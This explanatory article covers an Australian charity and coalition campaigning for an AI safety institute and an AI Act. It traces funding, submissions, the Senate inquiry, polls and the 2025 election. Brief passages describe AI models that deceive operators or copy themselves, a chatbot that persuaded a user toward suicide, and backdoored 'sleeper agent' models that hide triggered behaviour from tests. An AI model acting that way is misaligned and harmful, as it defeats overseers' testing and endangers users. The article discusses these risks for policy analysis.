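# Good Ancestors and Australians for AI Safety: the campaign for an Australian AI safety institute

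## Who are Good Ancestors and Australians for AI Safety?

Good Ancestors is a small Australian charity that lobbies the federal government about catastrophic risks, mainly from artificial intelligence. Greg Sadler, a former public servant, is its chief executive. The charity coordinates Australians for AI Safety, a coalition of researchers and members of the public who have signed open letters on AI policy since July 2023. By 2024 the coalition was asking for a government AI safety institute, and on 25 November 2025 the Australian Government announced one.

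An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and advises ministers and regulators. Britain founded the first in 2023. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) described its mission as producing research to inform British and international policymaking, and technical tools for governance and regulation. Much of the work is evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks with serious consequences, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. Sadler wrote in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that the British institute concentrates on capabilities that help malicious actors and on loss of control, which covers models that deceive their operators or copy themselves without human help. Britain had by then renamed it the AI Security Institute, which Sadler thought was perhaps a better name. The institute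 cannot ban a model or fine its maker, so its findings have an effect only if ministers, regulators and AI companies act on them. The Australian campaigners asked for a law as well as an institute.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026, so an institute has to keep testing new systems and revising its tests. This is also a reason for institutes to work together. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement under which the British and Australian institutes share information on frontier capabilities, collaborate on evaluation practice and exchange research findings.

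### The charity and its people

Good Ancestors began with a 2021 grant from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) and runs a grants programme for his readers' projects. The grant paid for Nathan Ashby, a regular commenter, to begin policy work in Australia. Scene Wiki's *Nathan Ashby*, part of an archive of the blog, links that early work to a group called Institute For Effective Policy, which was then seeking an amendment to a disaster-funding bill so that the money could also go to longer-term risks. Ashby later recommended a colleague, Sadler, to carry on the work. Alexander's June 2025 update, preserved in Scene Wiki's *Good Ancestors*, treats the institute and Good Ancestors as one organisation "after a change in name and leadership".

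Older documents call Good Ancestors "Good Ancestors Policy", "the Good Ancestors Project" or "GAP", and one of its submissions to the Department of Home Affairs uses both longer names. The longer names belong to two separate registered charities. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd* (2026), which republishes data from the Australian charity register, covers the lobbying body. CivicGraph's *The Good Ancestors Project Ltd* (2026) covers a second company in the same Melbourne suburb, Parkdale, whose listed website is the Wollemi Foundation's. The second company lists other charities as its beneficiaries, and in 2023 it received $1.3 million in donations and spent about the same amount. It seems to exist to pass donations on, so its turnover should not be mistaken for the lobbying budget.

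The charity has also changed how it describes itself. Its October 2023 submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*, opened by describing the charity as "dedicated to reducing existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In 2025, the press release *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* gave its aim as "improving long-term outcomes" through practical policy recommendations. The charity's agenda seems to have changed less than its wording. A 2025 job advertisement, *Policy Officer*, still listed catastrophic risk reduction and pandemic prevention alongside AI safety. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, Good Ancestors said about 80% of its effort goes to AI safety.

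Sadler had previously spent 15 years in the Australian public service. According to the charity, he held senior positions on catastrophic risk reduction, the COVID-19 response, cyber and critical infrastructure security, and counter-terrorism, and also worked as a senior political adviser. That experience is the main asset of such a small group, which had the equivalent of one full-time employee and six volunteers in 2023, according to the register data. Later grants paid for Luke Freeman, a former chief executive of Giving What We Can, and Emily Grundy, who had researched AI governance at MIT. The Manifund appeal also lists Nathan Sherburn as a team member. The policy officer's job paid A$80,000 to A$95,000.

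### A coalition of signatures

In 2023, Good Ancestors presented Australians for AI Safety as a separate project that it helped. Its page *Safe and Responsible AI* said that it "volunteered its support and expertise" to the coalition and that Sadler "acted as a spokesperson". By the 2025 election, Good Ancestors was more closely involved. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, a March 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credited it with leading the coordination over the previous few months. A press release from the same month, which the Journal of Cyber Policy published as *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, gave Sadler's title as coordinator.

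Australians for AI Safety (2024) openly identified Sadler as both the coalition's spokesperson and the charity's chief executive in a release publicising a joint submission from more than 40 experts.

The coalition appears to be a name under which people sign letters, with a website and a spokesperson but no formal membership or legal form of its own. Anyone could sign the 2025 letter, though the organisers preferred people with some connection to Australia. Signing a letter endorses only its text, so signatories do not necessarily support Good Ancestors' other proposals, and an academic who signed in 2023 did not necessarily approve the demands of 2025. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of support for a particular text at a particular date, and weaker evidence of a standing movement.

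### Who pays

Good Ancestors' largest publicly recorded funder is probably Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Its grant page, *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*, lists two grants totalling $582,000 over two years, though a list elsewhere on the Open Philanthropy site shows $580,236. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a single grant of $522,036, so the rest may have come from another donor. An aggregator page, Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy*, dates the award to December 2024 and lists a further $171,000 for that year without naming a funder.

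ACX Grants has funded Good Ancestors twice since Sadler took over. Manifund records $65,000 in the 2024 round, and Scott Alexander (2025) announced another $65,000 in *ACX Grants Results 2025*. On the Manifund page for the earlier grant, he gave its purpose as "lobbying in Australia", a blunter phrase than any the charity uses for itself. Britain's AI institute also funded Good Ancestors to research novel AI risks, though the charity doesn't give the amount. Good Ancestors was campaigning for an Australian safety institute at the time. Nothing suggests the British money was meant to support that campaign, but the two organisations had a shared interest.

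The register data include one year of accounts for Good Ancestors Policy Ltd. In 2023 it had revenue of $695,000 and expenses of $146,000, and ended the year with assets of $700,000. Only $27,000 of the revenue counted as donations, so most of the rest was presumably grants. These accounts predate the Open Philanthropy award and the later hiring, so they are a poor guide to the budget behind the 2025 campaign.

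Good Ancestors says it does not want more than half of its funding to come from a single donor. Open Philanthropy's grants come to roughly $291,000 a year, so the charity would need at least that much from everyone else. An ACX grant of $65,000 covers less than a quarter of it. Each extra dollar from a small donor lets the charity accept another from the large one, which is how donations "unlock" further money, as promised in the Manifund appeal. This works only while the large funder is willing to give more than the limit allows.

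Good Ancestors explains in its *Donation FAQs* that Australian donors can't claim tax deductions for gifts to it, because Australian law does not extend deductions to charities working on existential risk. It has lobbied to change that law.

### The ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, using evidence and argument. Part of it prioritises preventing human extinction, and most philanthropic money for AI safety has come from donors close to the movement. Good Ancestors is connected to the movement through its people, funders and ideas. Sadler sits on the boards or advisory boards of Effective Altruism Australia, Global Shield, Ashgro and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. A biography on the podcast site Metacast lists him as Secretary of Effective Altruism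 Australia and describes his job at Good Ancestors as translating the movement's ideas and research into policy. Freeman used to run Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a share of their income to effective charities.

A common objection to effective altruists in AI policy is that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as biased algorithms and scams. In its 2023 submission to the federal government, the charity asked for action on misinformation and algorithmic bias, on the worsening of those problems through deepfakes and personalised scams, and on the new dangers of future systems. In the July 2023 release from Australians for AI Safety, Sadler said the first letter's signatories were not alarmist and wanted AI safety "to be part of the mix, not ignored". This is a fair reply as far as the content of the documents goes, but they don't show how a small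 staff divides its time between current and future harms.

Doubts have come from inside the movement too. One donor gave the charity $5,000, the last of a budget they had to distribute through Manifund. The donor reasoned that Australia is small enough for a few people to make a difference, and that other countries sometimes copy its policies. Australia was the first country to introduce plain tobacco packaging, for example, and more than 20 others have since adopted it. But the donor was unsure that Australian policy mattered much for catastrophic risk, considered this kind of advocacy more speculative than direct research, and thought the charity was reasonably likely to close with or without the grant. The donor also declared a friendship with a former employee of the charity. The charity did not close, but it is still reasonable to ask how much Australia can affect AI systems built mostly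 in the United States and China.

Alexander answers that middle-sized countries help to set international standards, that companies usually comply with tolerable rules in any sizeable market, and that even one national safety institute would noticeably enlarge the field. Sadler, writing as Greg S on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, made a more defensive argument. He predicted that on its current course Australia would be "a skeptical voice" in any negotiations towards a global agreement. On that view, the first goal was to keep Australia from obstructing an agreement.

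### Outside game and inside game

The charity looks for what it calls a policy window, a moment when conditions make change possible. It then adapts existing research and proposals to Australia, builds public pressure through allies and the media (the "outside game"), and takes the proposals directly to advisers, officials and politicians (the "inside game").

Good Ancestors now does some of its own research. Over the summer of 2024–25, it ran a fellowship with Arcadia Impact. Its page *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* summarises the resulting papers, which include a proposal for an Australian AI Safety and Security Institute that could grow into a regional one. According to the page, the papers give their authors' opinions and not necessarily the charity's policy.

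For its public campaign, Good Ancestors has recruited church groups, unions, animal advocates and youth advocates. It has also run workshops that teach members of the public how a government consultation works and have them draft their own submissions. The Uniting Church in Australia Queensland Synod told its members in a leaflet that it and the Synod of Victoria and Tasmania were collaborating with Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety and Global Shield. It offered them postcards and a ready-made text to email to the industry minister, Tim Ayres. The leaflet names three partner organisations, but Sadler has a role in each of them, running Good Ancestors, speaking for Australians for AI Safety and holding a board or advisory seat at Global Shield.

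As evidence of its success, Good Ancestors reports hearing "echoes" of the outside game when it meets officials, who say they have heard similar ideas from other sources. These echoes show that the messages reach officials, but not that the other sources agree independently, because Good Ancestors had organised some of them and officials had no easy way of knowing this.

Several of the charity's claimed results can be partly checked. It says it persuaded the government to change the rules of a fund so that grants could address global catastrophic risks. It does not name the fund, but it is probably the Disaster Ready Fund, which spends $200 million a year on resilience to natural disasters. The charity's page *Disaster ready fund* confirms that it made a submission on the 2022 bill asking for catastrophic disasters to be explicitly included, but this does not prove that the submission caused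 the change. A change in the rules would also not guarantee a change in spending. In a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, Murn, a member of the public, complained that none of the fund's money had gone to mitigating natural catastrophic disasters and that almost half had gone to bushfires.

Good Ancestors makes a similar claim about tax deductions, saying it secured recommendations in government reviews to make more kinds of donations deductible, including those for catastrophic risk reduction. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, concluded in its philanthropy inquiry that the deduction system was "not fit for purpose" and needed reform. But many charities wanted that outcome, and it isn't known how much Good Ancestors contributed.

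Parliamentary records show that Sadler gave oral evidence to the Senate's 2024 inquiry into AI, but the claim that the charity was the only nonprofit to do so comes from its own statement to ACX. Its private work with politicians and officials is the hardest part to check. The charity reports about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as before, without giving the starting number, and says the government has used its briefs in internal decisions. It also says it cannot make all its evidence public, which is plausible for a lobbyist who needs officials' trust but leaves outsiders with little evidence to assess.

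### The government's papers, 2023 to 2024

The campaign's opportunities to influence policy were mostly government consultations. On 1 June 2023 the government published a report on generative AI from the Chief Scientist, along with a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, that asked the public how the government should govern the technology. The discussion paper came from the industry department under the minister Ed Husic, and responses were initially due by 26 July. Good Ancestors read the papers with some alarm, fearing that the government would disregard catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit. The coalition published its first letter while the consultation was open.

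In an interim response in January 2024, the government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI and leave low-risk uses largely alone. That September it published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, with ten guardrails that organisations could adopt at once, and consulted through a proposals paper on whether to impose ten mandatory guardrails on developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The first nine were much the same in both: accountability, risk management, data governance, testing, human oversight, telling people when they are dealing with AI, ways to challenge its decisions, openness along the supply chain, and record-keeping. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people affected by an organisation's systems, while the tenth mandatory one would have required a formal assessment to demonstrate compliance.

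For frontier AI, the definition of "high-risk" mattered more than the list. Under the proposals paper, a system could qualify because of its use, in hiring or medicine for instance, or because it was a general-purpose model so capable that nobody could foresee all its uses. The second criterion would have applied the guardrails to frontier models before anyone had put them to a particular use. Sadler led a workshop on the paper, advertised in Effective Altruism Sydney's *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws*, to help people write submissions on how to define and regulate high-risk AI. The government also asked whether to impose the duties by amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that would adapt those laws together, or passing a single Act for the whole economy. The coalition later campaigned for the last option, calling it an Australian AI Act.

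## How did they campaign, from the 2023 letter to the 2025 election?

Australians for AI Safety addressed its first open letter, in July 2023, to Ed Husic, then the industry minister. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing it, lists four requests. The signatories asked Husic to recognise that AI carries catastrophic and existential risks, to deal with those risks alongside better-known ones despite their uncertainty, to work with other countries on international governance, and to support AI safety research. Only the research request clearly implied spending.

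The main grievance was Husic's attitude. In *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Australians for AI Safety complained that he dismissed talk of catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". The release gave no date or occasion for the remark, so it is unclear whether he meant warnings of extinction in particular or the general tone of the debate. Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum in Melbourne, was disappointed that a 42-page discussion paper left out "the main thing people are talking about".

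The release described the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise but didn't say how many there were. One of them, Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University, wanted regulation to require transparency from AI labs. Sadler wrote on the forum that the letter had given the group a way to talk to government advisers and to experts less focused on safety. The letter also brought some press coverage. On 21 July Mulheron (2023) interviewed the computing academic Peter Vamplew for the radio programme The Wire. The programme's written introduction repeated parts of the release almost word for word.

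By the time the letter came out, about 50 people from the effective altruism and AI safety communities had attended Good Ancestors' workshops on Husic's consultation, in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere. In the organisers' feedback survey, around 75% said they were likely to make a submission, and around 70% said they would have been unlikely to make one without the workshop. Taken at face value, those figures would mean at most about 35 extra submissions, from people already sympathetic to the cause. But these were stated intentions, and the organisers did not report how many attendees answered.

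The letter's four requests did not include an AI safety institute. Only the press release raised the idea, mentioning testing bodies in Singapore and Europe and a proposed British one, and remarking that Australia had yet to propose "a national lab of this kind". The idea soon became a demand under another name. After the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments met to discuss AI risk, a signatory, Yanni Kyriacos, told politicians in an email that the group had called for "an AI Commission (or similar body)". The coalition's first clear request for an institute seems to date from 2024. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) traced the community's calls back to 2023, which is fair to people like Kyriacos but does not describe the first letter.

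### The Senate inquiry of 2024

In March 2024 the Senate set up a committee on the adoption of AI, chaired by Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party. More than 40 experts asked for an institute in a joint submission through Australians for AI Safety, and Good Ancestors sent its own submission. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists 245 public submissions, including separate ones from Loughhead, Kyriacos, the AI researcher Michael Kerrison and the robotics entrepreneur Hunter Jay. All four have appeared in the campaign's press releases, so their submissions shouldn't be counted as independent support.

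Sadler gave evidence on 16 August alongside Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a company that tests frontier models. Sadler told the senators that Australia's existing National AI Centre was meant to promote the adoption of AI, which competed with safety, and that an institute "on the UK model" could concentrate on the risks of the next generation of models. Pour, whose company would clearly benefit, added that an institute would help to create a new export industry.

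Microsoft had backed the idea at the same hearing. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, by Australians for AI Safety, reported that Lee Hickin, who leads the company's AI policy in Asia, told the committee that Australia had an opportunity to join the institutes forming in Britain, the United States, Japan and Korea. His reasons were learning, skills and national representation, and he did not mention catastrophe in the remarks the campaign chose to quote. The endorsement made the request look mainstream, and it carried little risk for Microsoft because such an institute could not block its products.

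The campaign's release said that testimony had "focused on" the need for an institute, which was true of these witnesses, but the hearing also covered Google's training data and the government's use of AI tools. The senators were interested. David Pocock, an independent, heard what Canada and Britain spend on their institutes and said, "That seems very doable to me." He asked Sadler and Pour for written details of how Australia might fund and structure one, and they replied within two weeks.

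The committee's majority made 13 recommendations in its November report, none of them for an institute. The first three were for a dedicated law on high-risk AI across the whole economy, with general-purpose models explicitly listed as a high-risk use. These were closer to what became the campaign's other demand. The rest concerned local AI capability, work, copyright, automated decisions and data centres.

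The institute appears instead in a separate statement, *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024), which recommended that the government fund "a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget". Sadler is the only witness Pocock quotes in support. This is good evidence that the campaign's testimony shaped a parliamentary recommendation, although only one senator made it.

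In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds, writing for the opposition Liberal–National Coalition, called the government's inaction on AI "a disgrace" but would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that changes to existing laws could not. They responded to the majority's recommendations and offered none of their own, so they took no position on an institute. The Australian Government (2026) did not respond to the report until April 2026, when it answered Pocock by pointing to the Institute it had already announced.

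### What Australia agreed to in Seoul

From August 2024, a central argument of the campaign was that Australia had already promised an institute. Australia had taken part in the AI summit in Seoul that May, and the campaign wrote that the participants had "committed" to "create or expand AI safety institutes". In a March 2025 release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy republished, the campaign called Australia the only signatory that had not met its commitment. Sadler said that making a formal commitment and not following through set "a dangerous precedent".

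The quoted words come from the middle of a sentence in paragraph 4 of the Seoul Declaration, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. In that sentence, the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by participants to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". Supporting efforts is weaker than promising to make one, and "and/or" allows a research programme or a regulator instead of an institute.

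The summit's other texts are no firmer. In an annex, the leaders commend the work of creating such institutions and express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. In a separate statement, ministers plan to share testing practices through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". None of the texts sets a deadline for creating institutes or the network. In its own summary, the Australian Government said it had agreed to a "focus on cooperation and advancing AI safety research". The summit therefore created a political expectation, since it would be odd to endorse a network and contribute nothing to it, but it did not oblige Australia to create an institute.

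In May 2025 Good Ancestors made a stronger claim, that Husic had personally promised an institute at the summit. He may have said something there that is not in the agreed texts, but the charity cited no statement. In August 2024, three months after the summit, the campaign itself had complained that Husic "has not said how Australia will approach the issue".

Whether Australia was the only signatory without an institute depends on which document and which institutions count. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' Declaration. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had established institutes since November 2023 and that the EU had an AI office with a safety unit. The campaign's August 2024 list added Canada and Korea. But Germany and Italy also signed, and neither appears in the campaign's lists of countries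 with institutes. They had one only if the EU's office counts for its members. By a standard that loose, Australia's National AI Centre might also count, though it is a poor fit.

The claim is much less plausible for the 27 countries that signed the ministers' statement, which include Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. A safer claim, though still awkward for the government, would have been that Australia was one of the few countries that backed the leaders' Declaration but had neither its own institute nor a share in the EU's office.

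### The election letter

On 24 March 2025, Australians for AI Safety published a second open letter, calling on the next government to create an AI safety institute and pass an Australian AI Act. Candidates could answer yes or no to these requests, unlike most of those made in 2023.

Early signatories included Toby Ord, the Australian philosopher at Oxford who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies how people and technical systems work together. Ord warned that Australia could end up with little say over the AI systems that would affect its future. The letter had more than 200 signatures by 7 April, and the campaign reported "hundreds" by mid-May. These totals include "concerned citizens" as well as experts and public figures, so comparing them with the 40 or so experts of 2024 doesn't show that professional support had grown.

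The letter argued that strict safety rules helped airlines grow by giving people reason to trust aircraft. Australians hesitate to use AI because they lack a similar assurance, it said, so regulation would speed up adoption. This was a shrewd argument to make to a government worried about productivity, but it supports the proposed Act better than the institute, because airlines answer to regulators that can ground their aircraft.

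Low trust has not obviously stopped Australians from using AI either. The Australian Government reported in 2026 that 40% of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI and that the country ranked highly for consumer use. The campaigners could reply that trust matters more in hospitals and banks than in everyday chatbots, and they may be right, but polls about AI in general don't show this.

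### The polls

The campaign relied heavily on a University of Queensland survey. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reported that four in five Australians wanted preventing catastrophic AI risks to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers surveyed 1,141 adults through an online panel in January and February 2024, with quotas for age, gender and state, and used census data to estimate the views of all Australian adults. Nine in ten wanted a national AI regulator like the one for medicines, and eight in ten wanted Australia to lead on international AI governance.

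The sampling looks sound, but the questions made concern easy to express, because respondents could agree that a disaster should be a priority without giving anything up. When a reader suggested that the survey had led people to voice more worry than they felt, one of the researchers acknowledged not knowing whether clearer trade-offs in the questions would have changed the answers. Respondents were also less hostile to AI than the headline suggests, with four in ten supporting its development and three in ten opposing it.

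In August 2024 the campaign overstated one of the survey results, writing that "most respondents" thought the government should focus on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Respondents had chosen their top three priorities, and this was the most popular choice, but that does not mean a majority chose it. The finding about a regulator is weak evidence of demand for an institute.

Some of the survey's authors also took part in the campaign. In July 2023 Alexander Saeri, using a Good Ancestors email address, was one of two contacts for people who wanted to get involved. In April 2025 the campaign quoted him as a University of Queensland researcher without mentioning that earlier role, and it put Jess Graham on its town hall panel. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded the survey. The survey was therefore not independent confirmation of the campaign's message, though none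 of this makes its figures wrong.

Other polls point the same way, but less strongly. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports whether people think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. In 2024, 52% thought the risks were greater and 45% the benefits, so the campaign was right to say "more than half", but only just. By 2026 the split was 64% to 34%. Charles Lyons-Jones, who oversees the poll, found the same trend across age, education and income groups.

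The campaign also cited a 2023 Ipsos survey in which Australians were more nervous about AI than people in any other country surveyed, and a University of Melbourne and KPMG study published shortly before the election. According to Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the study found that only a third of Australians trusted AI systems and more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation.

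Later poll results depended heavily on the question. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 64% in Lowy's poll the same year. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) gives the Safe AI Campaign's sample as 2,010 adults, surveyed in January. Lowy's two answers account for 98% of its respondents, so few took a middle position. The Safe AI Campaign's poll probably offered a middle option. Its respondents worried mostly about jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, rather than the catastrophic risks that Good Ancestors puts first.

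The Queensland researchers have since tested the aviation comparison. In a 2025 survey of 933 people, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust (University of Queensland, 2026). This supports the campaign's argument more directly than any evidence it had in 2025, but the survey measured people's predictions about their own trust, not whether they would use AI more.

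### The town hall, the scorecard and the result

The campaign organised an online town hall for 9 April. *The $600 Billion Question* (Australians for AI Safety, 2025) took its title from an unsourced estimate of what AI could add to the economy. Besides Graham, the panel was to include a law professor, an AI safety researcher and Jisoo Kim, a business founder and former media adviser to the prime minister Scott Morrison. Kim argued that businesses buying AI should have the same assurance as people buying a car, who don't have to crash-test it themselves. The Greens' AI spokesperson, David Shoebridge, had accepted an invitation. The organisers had also invited the Labor and Liberal spokespeople, Husic and Sussan Ley.

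The group also published a scorecard on which voters could look up where parties and candidates stood on the letter's two requests. These were the positions on 30 April, three days before the election:

| Party or candidate | AI safety institute | Australian AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | Yes | Yes |
| Animal Justice Party | Yes | Yes |
| Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Trumpet of Patriots | Yes | Yes |
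| David Pocock and some other independents | Yes | Yes |
| Libertarian Party | Opposed | Generally opposed |
| Liberal–National Coalition | No clear position | No clear position |
| Labor | No clear position | No clear position |

Parties from the Greens to the right-wing populist Trumpet of Patriots supported the proposals, as did independents, but none of them had any prospect of forming a government. The Libertarians dismissed the proposals as "government schemes". The Coalition attacked Labor in its reply for holding roundtables and commissioning reports, but committed to neither policy. Labor's entry leaves out that Husic had consulted on mandatory guardrails and that Labor senators had backed an AI law in the committee's majority report, but it was fair to record that the party went into the election without promising either measure.

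Minor parties mattered to the plan because the organisers, citing forecasts, put the chance of a hung parliament at about 40%. If neither major party had won a majority in the House of Representatives, whichever formed government would have needed support from independents or minor parties, who could have asked for an institute in return. This hope had some basis, as the Australian Election Study's *The 2025 Australian Federal Election* found that 25% of voters felt close to no party, the highest share on record.

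Labor nevertheless won 94 of the 150 seats, and that leverage disappeared. The government still needed other parties' votes in the Senate, but those parties could use their votes only on bills that came before them. They could not make the government introduce an AI Act, and the government did not need a bill to set up an institute inside a department.

On 14 May, Tim Ayres's first day as industry minister, the campaign sent him the open letter and copied in Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. Good Ancestors contrasted the two ministers with Husic, who it said had been slow to act, and presented both requests as ways to raise trust in AI and so help the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, with his productivity agenda. It also said "tens of thousands" of Australians had used the scorecard, which it took as a sign that AI safety was becoming a national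 issue. The charity published no traffic data, and looking up a candidate is weak evidence that AI changed anyone's vote.

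## Which rules for frontier AI do they want, and what became of those demands?

The 2025 open letter asked for an Australian AI Act without describing its contents. Good Ancestors gave the details in submissions to government inquiries, and over three years its requests became milder. In 2023 the charity wanted developers to prove that a model would behave predictably before they released it. By April 2026 it was mainly asking them to publish their test results and report incidents.

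### Proof before release

Good Ancestors Policy (2023) made its most demanding proposals to the New South Wales parliament. It proposed that a company could deploy a new frontier model in the state only after doing enough research into interpretability, or how a model arrives at its outputs, to satisfy the state government that unpredictable behaviour was "highly unlikely". Read strictly, this rule would probably have kept every new frontier model out of New South Wales, since the charity itself acknowledged "significant gaps in interpretability research". A single state would also have struggled to enforce the rule against services that people reach through a web browser.

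Good Ancestors' proposal on liability was more practical: it wanted the law to hold both the developer and the deployer of a model responsible for harm the model caused. It feared that developers would otherwise warn in the fine print that a model might misbehave, leaving the risk with businesses that had no technical means of fixing the model. As an example of such harm, it cited a chatbot that had persuaded a user to end his life. It also wanted the government to refuse to do business with developers who would not accept joint liability.

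It also wanted to ban AI tools with no legitimate use, which it called "toxic", except in settings such as research and law enforcement. Its example was apps that produce fake nude pictures of real people. It said that if companies failed to regulate themselves, the government should consider making it a crime to create or use models with dangerous capabilities and too few safeguards.

Good Ancestors based its case for these measures partly on an exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. It described no comparison with what the students could have found through a search engine, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots added. Australia already required permits for imported synthetic DNA, and the charity wanted the permits to oblige overseas laboratories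 to screen their orders, a change that made sense even if the chatbots added little.

New South Wales rated the risk of an AI system by how people used it. In its submission, Good Ancestors also called for a "second axis" to rate the dangers of the system itself. The federal guardrails paper of September 2024 later took a similar approach to general-purpose models.

The charity also doubted that human oversight would work for long. A skilled chess player can usefully check a weak program's suggestions, but once the program is much stronger, the player's corrections tend to make the result worse. Nobody could check thousands of games at once, either. Human oversight was nevertheless one of the ten mandatory guardrails that the campaign later wanted in law.

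### From liability to disclosure

In *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, Good Ancestors summarised its submission to a Treasury consultation that closed in November 2024. It kept the argument about liability but dropped the demand for proof. It argued that developers should bear the cost of the harm their systems cause, because Australian businesses feel pressure to adopt AI even when they cannot assess the risks. It also argued that penalties would work only if regulators could detect most risky behaviour and punish it heavily enough to change what companies do.

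Good Ancestors also wrote in the submission that two kinds of document some developers already produced, model cards and responsible scaling policies, could help adapt consumer law to AI. A model card describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. A responsible scaling policy sets out which safeguards a company will have in place before it builds or releases a more capable model.

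The coalition's Australian AI Act would have gone further than consumer law by imposing duties before anyone suffered harm. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), the Senate committee's majority wanted such an Act to define high-risk uses by general principles, supplemented by an open-ended list of examples. That would let the law cover new uses without an amendment each time. But the guardrails mostly prescribe processes and leave open which test result should stop a release, a question the 2023 submission had tried to answer.

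In 2025 the charity Good Ancestors addressed its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* to the newly elected government. The paper cited market forecasts that models with human-like cognitive abilities would arrive before the next election. It also quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026. It recommended that frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company controls serious risks, and "Model Scorecards", which give each model's capabilities, limitations and test results.

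These requests are much easier to meet than the 2023 test, and a government could adopt them without claiming to know whether a model is safe. Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

### How the April 2026 proposal would work

On 30 April 2026, Good Ancestors applied these ideas to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and communications networks. The government was consulting on changes to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. One would let the minister issue directions on security grounds more quickly, and another would let the minister restrict a high-risk vendor, product or service across a whole sector. In *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), the charity supported both changes. It also asked for two additions, because it thought the minister would lack the information to impose such a sector-wide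 restriction on an AI product.

The developer would first have to disclose a model's capabilities, known vulnerabilities and safety test results. The Australian AI Safety Institute, intelligence agencies or outside testers could then check those claims. Infrastructure operators, who must already manage risks in their supply chains, would use the same information when deciding whether to buy the product. Once the model was in use, its developer would report failures, security incidents and near misses to the government, and other businesses could report voluntarily. If the reports and tests pointed to a material risk to national security, the minister would have grounds to restrict the product.

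Good Ancestors compared this with aviation, where operators must report accidents and serious incidents, and with the monitoring of medical devices. It would also accept voluntary reporting to an existing agency at first, which could become compulsory later. If disclosure stayed voluntary, it wanted infrastructure operators to treat the lack of a detailed system card, a longer document similar to a model card, as almost certainly an unacceptable risk.

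The scheme is weak against one of the charity's own examples, the "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a particular condition triggers hidden behaviour. Such a model could pass the tests its developer publishes and the government repeats, and the first incident report might come after the damage. Disclosure would work better against the charity's other example, models whose safety measures users can easily remove, because testers can try to remove them.

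### The experts in the Stress Test

Good Ancestors cited its own *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test* (2025), by Sadler, Grundy, Freeman and Sherburn, as evidence that existing measures fell short. They gathered input from 64 experts, and between 78% and 93% rated the government's current measures for mitigating AI threats as inadequate, presumably depending on the threat. If everyone answered every question, that is roughly 50 to 60 people.

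Agreement on that scale has some value, because a government can use such a survey to see where specialists find gaps and, if the ratings differ between threats, to help decide which to look at first. The survey cannot establish how likely the threats are or whether a new law would reduce them. An expert who finds current measures inadequate may want an AI Act, a few amendments or just more staff at an existing regulator.

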